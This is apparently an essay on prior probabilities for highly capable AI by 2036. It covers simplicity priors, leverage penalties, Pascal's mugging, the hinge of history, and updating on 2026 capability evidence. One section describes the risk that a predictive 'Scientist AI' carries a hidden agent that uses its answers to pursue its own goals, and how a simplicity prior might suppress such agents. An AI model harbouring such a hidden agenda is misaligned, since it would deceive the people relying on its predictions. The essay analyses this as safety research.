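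Adding up the alternatives raises the prior enormously but still leaves it practically zero. Suppose the last four bits of every parameter could take any value without pushing the model below the threshold. There would then be 2^(4 trillion) acceptable versions, with a combined prior of 2^(−4 trillion), so developers who chose bits at random would never get a model that worked.

The most important mistake in the calculation is not checking whether greater complexity lowers the probability. For example, a panel of 100 switches might have only one correct setting. If the only signal is a light that comes on when all 100 switches are right, a person trying settings one after another will need about 2⁹⁹ attempts on average, or 6 × 10²⁹. If a meter shows how many switches are right, she can flip each switch once, flip it back if the reading falls, and finish within 100 attempts. The correct setting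 is equally complex in both cases, so the difference comes only from the feedback.

Training a neural network is more like using the meter. At each step, the training program calculates which small changes to the parameters would reduce the errors and makes them. Evolution had much cruder feedback, because it only kept the variants that reproduced more. It still produced the human genome, which takes about 6 billion bits to write down at two bits per letter. If each bit halved the probability, a particular human genome would have a prior of 2^(−6 billion), yet about eight billion people with such genomes are alive.

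Selection can also make a complex type common after it first appears. Suppose capable programs start out 1,024 times rarer than incapable ones, as they would be if each extra bit of complexity halved their probability and they needed ten extra bits. If people copy the capable ones twice as often in every round, the two kinds are equally common after ten rounds, and after twenty the capable ones are 1,024 times as common.

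A complex agent can come from a process with a short description, as AlphaZero did. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues note in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that the rules of Go fit on one page of code, while strong play needs a comparatively large neural network.

Developers also build on what already exists: next year's will start with this year's code, chips and data. Lattimore and Hutter define a version of complexity for a computer that already has some other information. For example, a list of the last digits of a million random numbers normally needs a very long description, but a computer that already holds the numbers needs only a very short one. So even someone who lowers the probability for each bit of complexity should count only the bits that the world doesn't yet contain.

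Training itself might still favor simpler algorithms. Carlsmith thinks this is plausible because an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other useful work. He also cites experiments in which networks with randomly chosen parameters tended to compute simple functions, where "simple" meant roughly that a standard compression method could shorten a list of their outputs. A theorem called the Levin bound seems to support this, since it implies that the probability of getting a function *f* from random parameters is at most 2^(−*K*(*f*) + *c*), where *K*(*f*) is the description length of *f* and *c* doesn't depend on *f*. But he suspects that the theorem is nearly trivial. Any probability distribution can be used to build a code that gives short names to its most probable outcomes, so those outcomes count as simple just because they are probable.

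The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, and they may well show a real bias toward simplicity. But training also discards functions that perform badly, so the bias mainly affects which of the well-performing functions training selects. It doesn't imply that training yields incapable models.

None of this shows that highly capable agents are probable. Feedback helps only if there are small improvements to find along the way, and a process that produces excellent chatbots might never produce an agent that outperforms every human expert. The test case shows only that a forecaster can't infer such a failure from the size of the file.

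### Hidden agents inside a world model

The second premise works much better when the question is what an AI system believes. Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing any goals. It would consider many theories of how the world works and weight each by a simplicity prior multiplied by how well it predicts the data. They worry that a theory could explain the data and also contain a hidden agenda, in effect an agent that uses the system's answers to pursue its own goals.

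They give two reasons to think this would be difficult. First, an agenda needs extra bits beyond those that describe the world. Ten extra bits divide the theory's prior by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would probably need many more. Second, the agenda would make the theory's predictions worse, because the system has limited computing power and whatever it uses on a long-term plan to take control is unavailable for predicting the data.

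A simplicity prior makes sense here because the hypotheses are rival theories of the same data and the designers can build the prior into the system. The prior penalizes only agents hidden in the predictor, so the argument has no bearing on whether anybody will build highly capable AI. A theory with no hidden agent could predict with great confidence that somebody will. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to understand dangerous agents and predict their behaviour without being an agent itself.

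Even in this setting, the factor of 1,024 applies to each agenda separately, and there are 1,024 possible ten-bit additions to a theory. If one in a hundred of them produced a hidden agent that predicted the data equally well, there would be about ten such theories, with a combined weight of about 1% of the honest theory's. Making the agendas longer wouldn't help on its own. With twenty bits, each theory would have about a millionth of the honest theory's weight, but there would be about a million possible additions, so if one in a hundred still worked, the total would again be about 1%. The argument therefore holds only if a tiny share of additions work or the loss in predictive accuracy is large. Bengio and colleagues say this threat needs more research, and they leave open which language should be used to measure a theory's length.

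*Low Temperature Solomonoff Induction* considers what to do if a hidden agenda is very cheap. Suppose that adding a goal to an accurate world model takes only one bit. The version with the goal then has half the weight of the honest version, far too much for a system whose job is to check other systems' plans for danger. The proposal is to make the penalty steeper, so that each bit divides the prior by 4 or 8 instead of 2:

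weight ∝ 2^(−*L*/*T*)

Here *L* is the program's length and *T* is a number called the temperature. Solomonoff's rule has a temperature of 1. A temperature of 1/2 divides the weight by 4 for each bit of length, and a temperature of 1/3 divides it by 8.

For an agenda that adds one bit to have a millionth of the honest theory's weight, each extra bit would have to divide the prior by a million. But the same rule would apply to honest theories, so a true theory ten bits longer than a false rival would start with 10⁻⁶⁰ of the rival's weight and need an enormous amount of evidence to become as probable.

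The same essay explains why a steeper penalty also gives arbitrary results. Suppose we count one program as two, each one bit longer, that differ only in a last bit which does nothing. Under Solomonoff's rule, each has half the original weight, so the total is unchanged. If each extra bit divides the weight by 4 instead, the pair has only half the original weight, even though both programs do exactly what the original did. A steeper penalty also makes the choice of programming language matter more. The worst problem for a safety check is that an estimated 5% risk of harm could shrink just because the theories that predicted the harm were slightly longer than the others.

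Halving the probability with each added bit exactly offsets the doubling in the number of possible strings, which is a good reason to prefer halving to dividing by 4 or 8. But this doesn't justify applying the rate to one string and ignoring all the others that would make the same claim true.

### When a simplicity discount is legitimate

A forecaster can reasonably lower a prior for complexity if the following conditions hold:

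- The hypotheses exclude one another, and each says enough to predict the relevant evidence.
- She measures them all in one language, chosen before she knows which hypothesis it favours, and the result doesn't change much in other ordinary languages.
- She adds up all the versions of a hypothesis that would make her claim true.
- She has a reason for the size of the discount, such as a count of the alternatives or evidence that the process producing the objects favours simple ones.

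Suppose she considers the hypothesis that AI progress will stop in March 2029. Specifying one of the next 128 months takes seven bits. If she has no reason to favour any month, she should give this hypothesis 1/128 of the probability that progress stops at some point in those 128 months. But if she wants to know whether progress will stop at all in that time, she has to add the probabilities for all 128 months, which cancels the factor of 1/128.

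The claim that a highly capable agent will exist by 2036 is like the question about all 128 months, but with vastly more versions to add up, so a discount based on the length of one agent's program doesn't apply. Complexity could still matter if it makes such an agent harder to build, for example because many parts have to work together before developers see any improvement. In that case, the first-trial probability should be lower, unless the reference class already accounts for the difficulty.

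## Deciding whether extraordinary influence calls for a lower prior

If highly capable AI arrives soon and shapes everything that comes after it, people alive today may be able to affect an enormous number of others. Some people doubt that it will arrive soon because it seems suspicious that we should happen to live at such an influential time. A leverage penalty quantifies this suspicion by lowering the prior in proportion to how many others a person or period would supposedly affect.

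The leverage penalty doesn't depend on description length, unlike a discount for complexity, though the two are easy to confuse because both seem to count against superintelligence. "One person will decide the fate of a trillion others" is about as long as the same claim about ten others, but its leverage penalty is a hundred billion times larger.

### Pascal's mugging

The penalty began as an answer to a puzzle about decisions. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an unimaginable number of people. In his essay *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), the stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars. A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.

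The stranger is almost certainly lying. But someone who chooses actions by expected value multiplies the number of lives by the probability that the offer is real, so she needs to know whether that probability is below one in a googolplex.

A simplicity prior, which halves the probability for each added bit of complexity, doesn't make the stranger's claim improbable enough to offset a promise of a googolplex lives. If he had promised only a googol lives, 332 bits would be enough, because 2⁻³³² is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and a full description of his home universe and motives might well take more than that. Offsetting a googolplex would take more than a googol bits, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The real description is nowhere near that long, because a googolplex can be defined in a few words.

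The offer has to be this large to cause trouble. In Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger stresses that his powers are "strictly finite" and offers a quintillion (10¹⁸) days of happiness. Yudkowsky thinks that offer is too small, because he would readily put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below 1 in 10¹⁸.

Even without a mugger, an agent that considers every computable hypothesis will keep finding stranger ones with more at stake, and the stakes can grow faster than the probabilities shrink. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Pascal's Mugging* describes a proof by Peter de Blanc that the expected value of every option is undefined for such an agent if there is no upper limit on how much an outcome can be worth. The agent then couldn't use expected value to compare options, even in everyday decisions.

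Yudkowsky came to regret the name "Pascal's mugging" because people began using it for any high-stakes appeal that made them feel pressured. The puzzle is about tiny probabilities, and a probability isn't tiny just because the stakes are high. Davidson's 8% probability of AGI by 2036 is far too high to qualify.

### A penalty in proportion to influence

Robin Hanson proposed a solution based on counting people. In a population of any size, only a small share of people can each decide the fate of a huge number of the others.

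Yudkowsky's version of the argument assumes that a person's fate is decided on at most ten occasions, with at most ten people responsible each time. Each person's fate therefore depends on at most 100 such decisions by individuals, and a population of *P* people has at most 100*P* of them. Somebody who decides the fate of *X* people accounts for *X* of these, so no more than 100*P*/*X* people can have that much influence. The chance that a person picked at random has it is at most

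100 / *X*

If we ignore the 100, the penalty gives the stranger's promise to save *X* lives a prior of 1/*X*. Suppose he then produces evidence that is a thousand times more probable if he is telling the truth than if he isn't.

| Lives promised | Prior | Expected lives saved | Expected lives saved after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million | 1 in a million | 1 | About 1,000 |
| A trillion | 1 in a trillion | 1 | About 1,000 |
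| A googolplex | 1 in a googolplex | 1 | About 1,000 |

The stranger no longer gains anything by naming a bigger number, only by offering better evidence.

One expected life for five dollars is still a bargain, though, and the buyer can negotiate a lower price. Yudkowsky imagines her asking for one five-hundredth as many lives for a penny. The smaller promise is 500 times as probable, so she gets one expected life for a penny. There are also infinitely many possible values of *X*, and if each contributes one expected life, the total is infinite again.

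He therefore combines the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty. If *K* is the description length of a scenario,

prior ∝ 2^(−*K*) / *X*

If a scenario that takes *K* bits to describe and has *X* lives at stake gets a prior of 2^(−*K*)/*X*, it contributes 2^(−*K*) expected lives. These contributions add up to no more than 1 across all scenarios, so the total is finite. For example, a 20-bit scenario with a million lives at stake gets a prior of about 10⁻¹² and contributes about a millionth of an expected life.

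The two penalties depend on different features of a scenario. Only the first applies to an intricate machine that affects nobody, whereas a simple button that destroys the world is penalized mainly under the second. Yudkowsky couldn't think of a better prior, but he called his proposal "both recent and weak even by my standards".

### Evidence that the penalty can't accept

A penalty steep enough to stop the mugger may also stop a person from learning from evidence. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a woman refuses the mugger, and he tears a fiery hole in the sky that everyone on the street can see. She now accepts that he has strange powers but still won't believe that he can save a googolplex of people. Her prior for that was one in a googolplex, so she would need a likelihood ratio with about 10¹⁰⁰ digits. But Yudkowsky's absurdly generous upper limit for everything a person could perceive in a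 century is a ratio with only about 10²⁶ digits.

A few days later, a colleague at her physics institute discovers simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. She rejects those too, because they would give the present generation more influence than her prior allows. If the equations were true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to run a googolplex of minds, and people on Earth today could prevent this by destroying themselves.

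This second case is the more damaging objection, because the equations are an ordinary scientific claim that doesn't refer to anyone's influence. A forecaster would make the same mistake with AI if she watched a highly capable system at work and insisted that it must be fake because a real one would make her generation too important.

One reply is that the penalty is much smaller for the universe we seem to live in. Yudkowsky assumes, very loosely, that the galaxies within reach could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the roughly 10¹¹ humans who have ever lived share responsibility for them. The prior probability of being in such a position is about 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes about 226 bits of evidence to overcome. He thinks anyone can get this much evidence by looking around a room, since almost nobody except an early inhabitant of Earth would see the same things.

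Most of the improbability therefore comes from being an Earthling at all. If only 10,000 people in history make a major contribution to saving the galaxies, the further one-in-ten-million chance of being one of them adds only about 23 bits. A sceptic who uses the penalty to dismiss such a person ought to doubt even more strongly that the person lives on Earth at this point in history. But this reply assumes that our experiences are what they seem. If most minds with experiences like ours live in simulations, such minds have much less influence on average.

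Another reply is that the target should hand over the money without believing the stranger. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more probable when he is telling the truth, her probability that he is rises from 1/*X* to about 10⁹/*X*, and the expected benefit of paying is a billion lives. Yudkowsky finds this "a bit suspicious", because she pays while maintaining that the payment almost certainly achieves nothing. This reply doesn't help a forecaster, who has to report the probability itself, which is still practically zero.

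Yudkowsky prefers to treat such evidence as a sign that the prior was wrong. If someone gives a claim a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then meets evidence of 10¹⁰ to 1 in its favour, she should check whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether she was justified in being so confident, rather than settle on 10⁻⁹⁰. He admits that this breaks the rules of probability, but argues that a mind with limited computing power has to do it. This approach also requires actual evidence, so the stranger can't get the money by asking her to imagine the hole in the sky.

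A forecaster can get much the same effect without breaking any rules by allowing for the possibility that the penalty is a mistake. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that it is, and would give the event a 10% prior without the penalty. Her prior is then at least 0.1% however many people the event would affect, and evidence of 1,000 to 1 raises it to about 50%. This works for a forecast but not for the stranger's offer, because if the probability stays at 0.1%, he can make the offer look worth accepting by naming a large enough number.

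### Whether this is the most influential period

The same suspicion can apply to a whole period instead of a person. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "We live during the hinge of history". In *Are We Living At The Hinge Of History?*, MacAskill (2020) makes this precise by defining the influentialness of a time as how much expected good someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly then, rather than investing it. The hinge claim becomes that we are among the most influential of the vast number of people who will ever live. He concludes that it is "quite unlikely to be true".

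He has a practical reason for asking. At a real return of 5% a year, invested money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so people who want to benefit the distant future need a good reason to spend it now, such as living at an unusually influential time.

MacAskill's first argument, as described in Andreas Mogensen's reply, *The hinge of history hypothesis*, is that we should set our prior as if we were a random sample from all the observers in our reference class. If the class has *N* members and only *m* of them can count as the most influential, our prior for being among them is *m*/*N*, which is tiny if the future is vast. His other argument, an inductive one, is that people have become more influential as their knowledge has grown, so we should expect later generations to be more influential than we are.

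In *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, Snodin wishes MacAskill had given numbers for his prior or posterior. Karnofsky gives numbers for a similar argument about centuries in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). Depending on the definition of "human", humans have existed for 50,000 to 5 million years, or 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is as long as the past, the prior that any given century is the most important is between 1/1,000 and 1/100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior is below 1/10,000,000.

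These numbers come from treating every century as equally likely to be the most important. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a prior that favours early periods instead. Such a prior is worth considering because early generations can affect everyone who comes after them, and because Parfit expected humanity's situation to become less critical once people had spread through space.

A simple prior of this general kind, for an endless future, gives the *n*th century a probability of

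1 / (*n*(*n* + 1))

If none of the first 999 centuries was the most influential, the thousandth has a 1/1001 chance of being so, which is what Laplace's rule gives after 999 failures. If we instead give ten million centuries equal weight, the thousandth has only about a one in ten million chance, even after we rule out the first 999. A longer future widens the gap because it lowers only the second number. MacAskill considers earlier generations less influential than ours, so he has no reason to object to ruling them out.

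The disagreement is mainly about whether being early is evidence of being influential. MacAskill's definition makes this hard to settle because it depends partly on what people know. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the entire future of humanity, but had no way of knowing it, was not influential in his sense. Early people have more history ahead of them than later people do, but they understand less about how to change it.

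Equal weights are hard to defend once we know how early we are, unless these two effects happen to cancel out. But even the early-favouring prior gives the thousandth century only about one chance in a thousand, so the hinge claim still needs specific evidence. MacAskill accepts that there is some but, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, doesn't consider it strong enough to overcome his two arguments.

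His conclusion doesn't imply that capable AI is unlikely. AGI could arrive in 2035 without making the preceding years influential, if nobody could tell in advance what would improve the outcome. MacAskill makes a similar point about human extinction, noting that a high risk nobody could reduce would give us no reason to spend now.

### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, considers how good a forecast of transformative AI has to be before anyone should take it seriously. By transformative AI, he mainly means AI that could automate nearly all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He puts the chance of such AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

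His first reaction to such numbers was that they were too wild. He thinks this reaction usually comes from a simple comparison that makes a claim look improbable. If a founder announces that her company will be the next Google, for example, people think of the enormous number of startups that weren't. He considered the comparisons that might create a similar presumption against transformative AI.

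He once found the argument about centuries the most persuasive. He now replies that anyone who expects humanity to last for billions of years should also think that we are among the very earliest humans. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and has already produced computers and spacecraft. If it will launch a stable, galaxy-wide successor within the next 1,000 centuries, each century has on average a 1/1,000 chance of being when that happens.

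He gives this century a 15–30% chance of being the most important in one sense or another. Moving from a prior of 1/1,000 to that range requires a likelihood ratio of roughly 180 to 430. He adds that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all previous history, and that it can't keep growing at the current rate for more than another 80 centuries or so. These facts make the present unusual, but he doesn't show that they justify a likelihood ratio of even 180. He has greatly weakened this presumption but not removed it, and he agrees that a burden of proof remains.

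Much less evidence is needed if the prior is based on the short history of AI research. Getting from Davidson's 20% by 2100 to Karnofsky's two-thirds takes a likelihood ratio of only 8. For 2060, getting from 13% to 50% takes a ratio of about 7. The forecasts don't cover quite the same event, since Davidson's are for AGI and Karnofsky's are for transformative AI, which might arrive without AGI.

Karnofsky thinks the record of economic growth is a reason to be sceptical that transformative AI will arrive by 2036. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for more than 200 years, and transformative AI might raise that to 100% or more. But he argues that growth has mostly been accelerating over the whole of economic history. One model that extrapolates this longer trend predicts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He concedes that the model can't fully account for a change as sudden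 as the Industrial Revolution, and that it is still debated whether growth accelerated steadily or in separate jumps. These problems make the model a poor forecast, but it still shows that steady growth isn't the only trend one could extrapolate.

Karnofsky also considers the complaint that enthusiasts have always thought human-level AI was close. A review of past predictions found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, when he thinks expectations were probably too high. After about 1973, few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. One period of excessive optimism is much weaker evidence against today's forecasts than a long series of failed forecasts would be. Karnofsky discloses that the research he relies on for effort, growth and hype all came from Open Philanthropy,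 so his replies are less independent of one another than they look.

Some presumptions are more general. Most people who claim that their cause has enormous stakes must be wrong, and no established field of experts supports Karnofsky's forecasts. He objects that people living in the most important century would reliably conclude that they weren't living in it if they followed rules like these. His objection isn't decisive, because a rule that misleads people in one century in ten million is right nearly all the time. It is stronger against a rule that no realistic amount of evidence could overturn, like the one that led the physicist to reject her colleague's equations.

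### The system and a person's influence over it

A leverage penalty applies to claims about someone's position, such as the claim that a particular person or century will affect a certain number of others. The claim that a highly capable agent will exist by the end of 2036 isn't about anyone's position, so the penalty doesn't apply to it. A forecaster can check this by asking whether the claim's probability should depend on who makes the forecast.

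MacAskill mentions a farmer in the Central African Republic who couldn't take advantage of unusual opportunities to shape the future, even if they existed. Suppose this farmer and an engineer at a leading AI company have the same evidence about AI. The engineer could influence the system's design, but the farmer almost certainly couldn't. If the penalty applied to the system's existence, the engineer would have to assign it a lower probability than the farmer does, although they are predicting the same event.

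A penalty on a longer chain of claims is harder to dismiss. Karnofsky gives at least a 50% chance that transformative AI would soon lead to a world in which humans are no longer the main force. Given that, he sees at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them could create a stable civilisation across the galaxy for billions of years. Someone who accepts both estimates but assigns the whole chain a prior of one in ten million can't give transformative AI this century more than a four in ten million chance. The arithmetic is correct, and it may best explain why the whole forecast strikes people as too wild.

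However, a low prior for the whole chain doesn't determine which link is weak. She could keep an 8% probability for the AI system and give the remaining links a combined probability of about 1 in 800,000, perhaps because she doubts that a civilisation can last for billions of years, or that anything done this century will still matter by then. This is usually the better choice, because we have far more direct evidence about AI systems than about civilisations that span a galaxy.

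She should also check whether her reference class already includes the discount. Davidson bases one of his upper limits on how rarely new technologies have transformed society, so lowering the prior again because AGI would be so momentous would count that rarity twice. If she also wants to estimate her own influence, she can multiply the probability that the system will exist by the chance that she would affect the outcome if it did, and apply any leverage penalty only to the second number.

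## Updating the prior and the timeline

Davidson's method gives AGI a probability of around 4% by the end of 2036, while a forecaster who accepts a steep discount for complexity or influence might start at 0.1% or less. Neither number includes evidence about what AI systems can do. There was plenty of that evidence by late 2026, but the probability she should reach after updating on it still depends heavily on her prior.

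Suppose a forecaster thinks the evidence is 20 times more likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 than if it won't. If she starts at 4%, her odds go from 4:96 to 80:96, a probability of about 45%. If she starts at 0.1%, her odds go from 1:999 to 20:999, or about 2%. She would then need a ratio of about 1,000, instead of 20, to reach 50%.

| Prior | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 20 | Ratio of 100 | Ratio of 1,000 |
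|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 4% | 17% | 45% | 81% | 98% |
| 8% | 30% | 63% | 90% | 99% |

If two people agree on every likelihood ratio, the ratio between their odds never changes. Someone who starts at 4% will always have about 42 times the odds of someone who starts at 0.1%. Their probabilities converge only once the evidence is strong enough to make both nearly certain.

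Lasting disagreement is common in practice too. A reader of the August 2026 timelines update by the AI Futures Project (2026) pointed out that two of its forecasters, Kokotajlo and Lifland, had worked together for years without their views converging. One of the two agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

### Estimating a likelihood ratio

To estimate a likelihood ratio, a forecaster imagines she hasn't seen the evidence yet and asks how probable it would be with and without AGI by 2036. The second probability is harder to estimate, because it covers worlds where AGI arrives in 2040, in 2100 or never.

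Suppose an AI system answers nearly every question on a very hard mathematics test in 2026. She might give this a 60% chance if AGI arrives by 2036, 30% if it arrives between 2037 and 2060, and 5% if it arrives later or never. It's easiest to update the probabilities of all three periods at once, the way Davidson reweights competing rules.

| AGI arrives | Prior | Chance of the evidence | Product | Posterior |
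|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 4% | 60% | 2.4% | 18% |
| 2037 to 2060 | 24% | 30% | 7.2% | 55% |
| Later or never | 72% | 5% | 3.6% | 27% |

The likelihood ratio for AGI by 2036 is about 5 here. If she had put 72% on the middle period and 24% on the last one, the ratio would have been only 2.5, because the evidence would have been less surprising without AGI by 2036. So there is no single correct ratio, even for people who agree about how AI works. The table also shows that impressive results can move a timeline a long way without making AGI likely in the next ten years. Here they mostly move probability from the distant future to the middle of the century.

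Combining several pieces of evidence requires the same care as combining the conditions in a forecast like Sanders's, because the pieces may not be independent. Three independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, would raise a 4% prior to 84%. But if the first result makes the other two unsurprising, their ratios might be only 1.5 and 1.2, which gives a combined ratio of 9 and a posterior of 27%.

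### Counting a trend twice

One of Davidson's priors already assumes that spending on the largest training runs will grow. If spending turns out higher than he assumed, a forecaster should recalculate the number of trials, but she shouldn't also count the higher spending as separate evidence that AGI is near. When she updates on the new systems' abilities, she should ask how probable those abilities are if AGI is near and if it isn't, given how much companies spent.

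Different methods can agree because they share a mistake. The AI Futures Project used three methods to predict when AI companies would rather lose their human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The methods extrapolate the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and the revenue of the leading AI company. All three gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But better models would increase all three quantities, and the same few people chose the settings for all three methods. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland saw the output of a simplified version first. The agreement is some evidence against a blunder in any one method, but it is much weaker evidence than agreement between three unrelated sources would be.

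METR's November report on Anthropic and the new forecasts it prompted should also count as a single piece of evidence. *Quickly, There's No Time* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months, so anyone who had believed them should have updated much earlier.

### Longer tasks

METR measures the length of tasks an AI system can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. This is the public measure closest to the idea of an agent, since longer tasks usually involve more steps without help. At the 80% success threshold, the best system's figure was a few seconds in early 2020. In April 2026 it was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

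*METR Time Horizons*, an essay about this trend, argues that at least one of three things must be true: the benchmarks can reach their ceiling without AGI, the recent pace of one doubling every three and a half months is temporary, or AGI is on course for the late 2020s. The first two describe what the trend would look like if AGI were still far off. Neither is far-fetched, because the tasks all involve software, which AI companies have concentrated on, and a program can usually check whether a solution works.

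The best evidence for the first reading comes from OpenAI and Google, which have published how often their systems succeed at tasks that their own staff assign. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates from these data that, after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, the systems reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. METR had expected some gap, because its task lengths are for generally skilled programmers and a specialist can be up to ten times faster, but this gap is larger than it expected.

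A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, the figure for real work would reach today's benchmark figure in under two years. However, the same essay finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies, so we can't assume that doubling time. These data are therefore strong evidence against AGI in 2027 but only weak evidence against AGI by 2036, since many scenarios in which it arrives in 2034 would also include unreliable systems in 2026.

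### Hard tests that stopped being hard

FrontierMath is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most forecasters. Todd later reported that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Survey respondents underestimated progress on unsolved problems even more. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. A year later, according to Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), the median expert still gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. An AI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, although checking the proof could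 take years.

Even if AGI were far off, we would expect AI to pass most tests eventually. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, and that test questions sometimes leak into training data. Systems can also practise mathematics at huge scale because programs can check many of the answers. Solutions to open problems are better evidence than another high test score, because leaked answers can't explain them. But mathematics is only one part of AGI, and perhaps one of the parts that suits AI best.

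Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration more broadly. It fitted several curves to past data on four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures also showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, systems that work through a problem at length before answering. However, a large but temporary boost from a single new method would look much the same at first.

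### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems can do much of the work of improving AI, progress could become faster than any past trend suggests. The main outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) (roughly, "Anthropic hasn't put the brakes on AI") reports that METR compared the current pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025. METR's central estimate was that the pace had doubled, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause.

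A company could show such a speed-up for several ordinary reasons even if AGI were still far off. METR warned that the earlier period might have been unusually slow and that its index favours tasks that are easy to check. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic was also catching up with its rivals for part of this time. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, and their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed.

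The report's findings surprised its own investigators, which makes it less likely that they found only what they were looking for. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year. Readers still can't check the redacted evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended withholding it in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

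The company's staff gave a far more dramatic estimate in informal polls, saying that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A forecaster should give this figure a likelihood ratio close to 1, because enthusiastic staff would probably report large gains in either case. METR called the polls very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

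Experiments have the opposite problem. METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers by having them do some tasks without AI, but a growing number refused to take part because they didn't want to work without it. Those who took part probably benefited less from AI than those who refused, so the measured speed-up was probably too low.

### Updating on a surprise

Lifland and colleagues had an unusually explicit prior for METR's result. They think the report implies that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was below 4% under even the most aggressive settings of their forecasting model.

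In one update, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. In those futures, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace a company's whole human research staff, was February 2027. They got later dates when they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May.

This applies the ordinary rules of probability by simulation, but it treats the speed-up as a fact when METR's estimate is very uncertain. Someone who gives the speed-up a 4% prior, and thinks METR's report is ten times more likely if the speed-up is real than if it isn't, should raise her probability to only 29%. A result that had such a low probability under a model is also evidence against the model itself, including the part that turns a speed-up into an arrival date. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in their model and couldn't reach a firm conclusion,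 so they also used simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

### Combining the evidence

Here is how a forecaster might combine all this to estimate the probability of AGI by 2036. The ratios are guesses, and each is conditional on the evidence above it.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Rapid growth in task length | 4 |
| Saturated tests and solutions to open problems | 1.5 |
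| Faster progress at Anthropic | 2 |
| Short tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google | 0.7 |
| All four | 8.4 |

Davidson's central estimate for 2036 is 4.6% after accounting for the failures up to 2025. A ratio of 8.4 raises this to 29%, but it raises a prior of 0.1% only to 0.8%.

The result is very sensitive to the guessed ratios. If all four were twice as large, 4.6% would become 87%, and if all four were half as large, it would become 2.5%. A forecaster who tends to be slightly too impressed or too dismissive will make the same error in each ratio, and the errors multiply. She should therefore also judge the evidence as a whole and check that the two answers roughly agree.

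### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) lets us test low probabilities against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting competitions. Hadshar explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that participants forecast alone and in teams over four stages, and that the organisers gave prizes for good written arguments. For distant events, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group, because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy.

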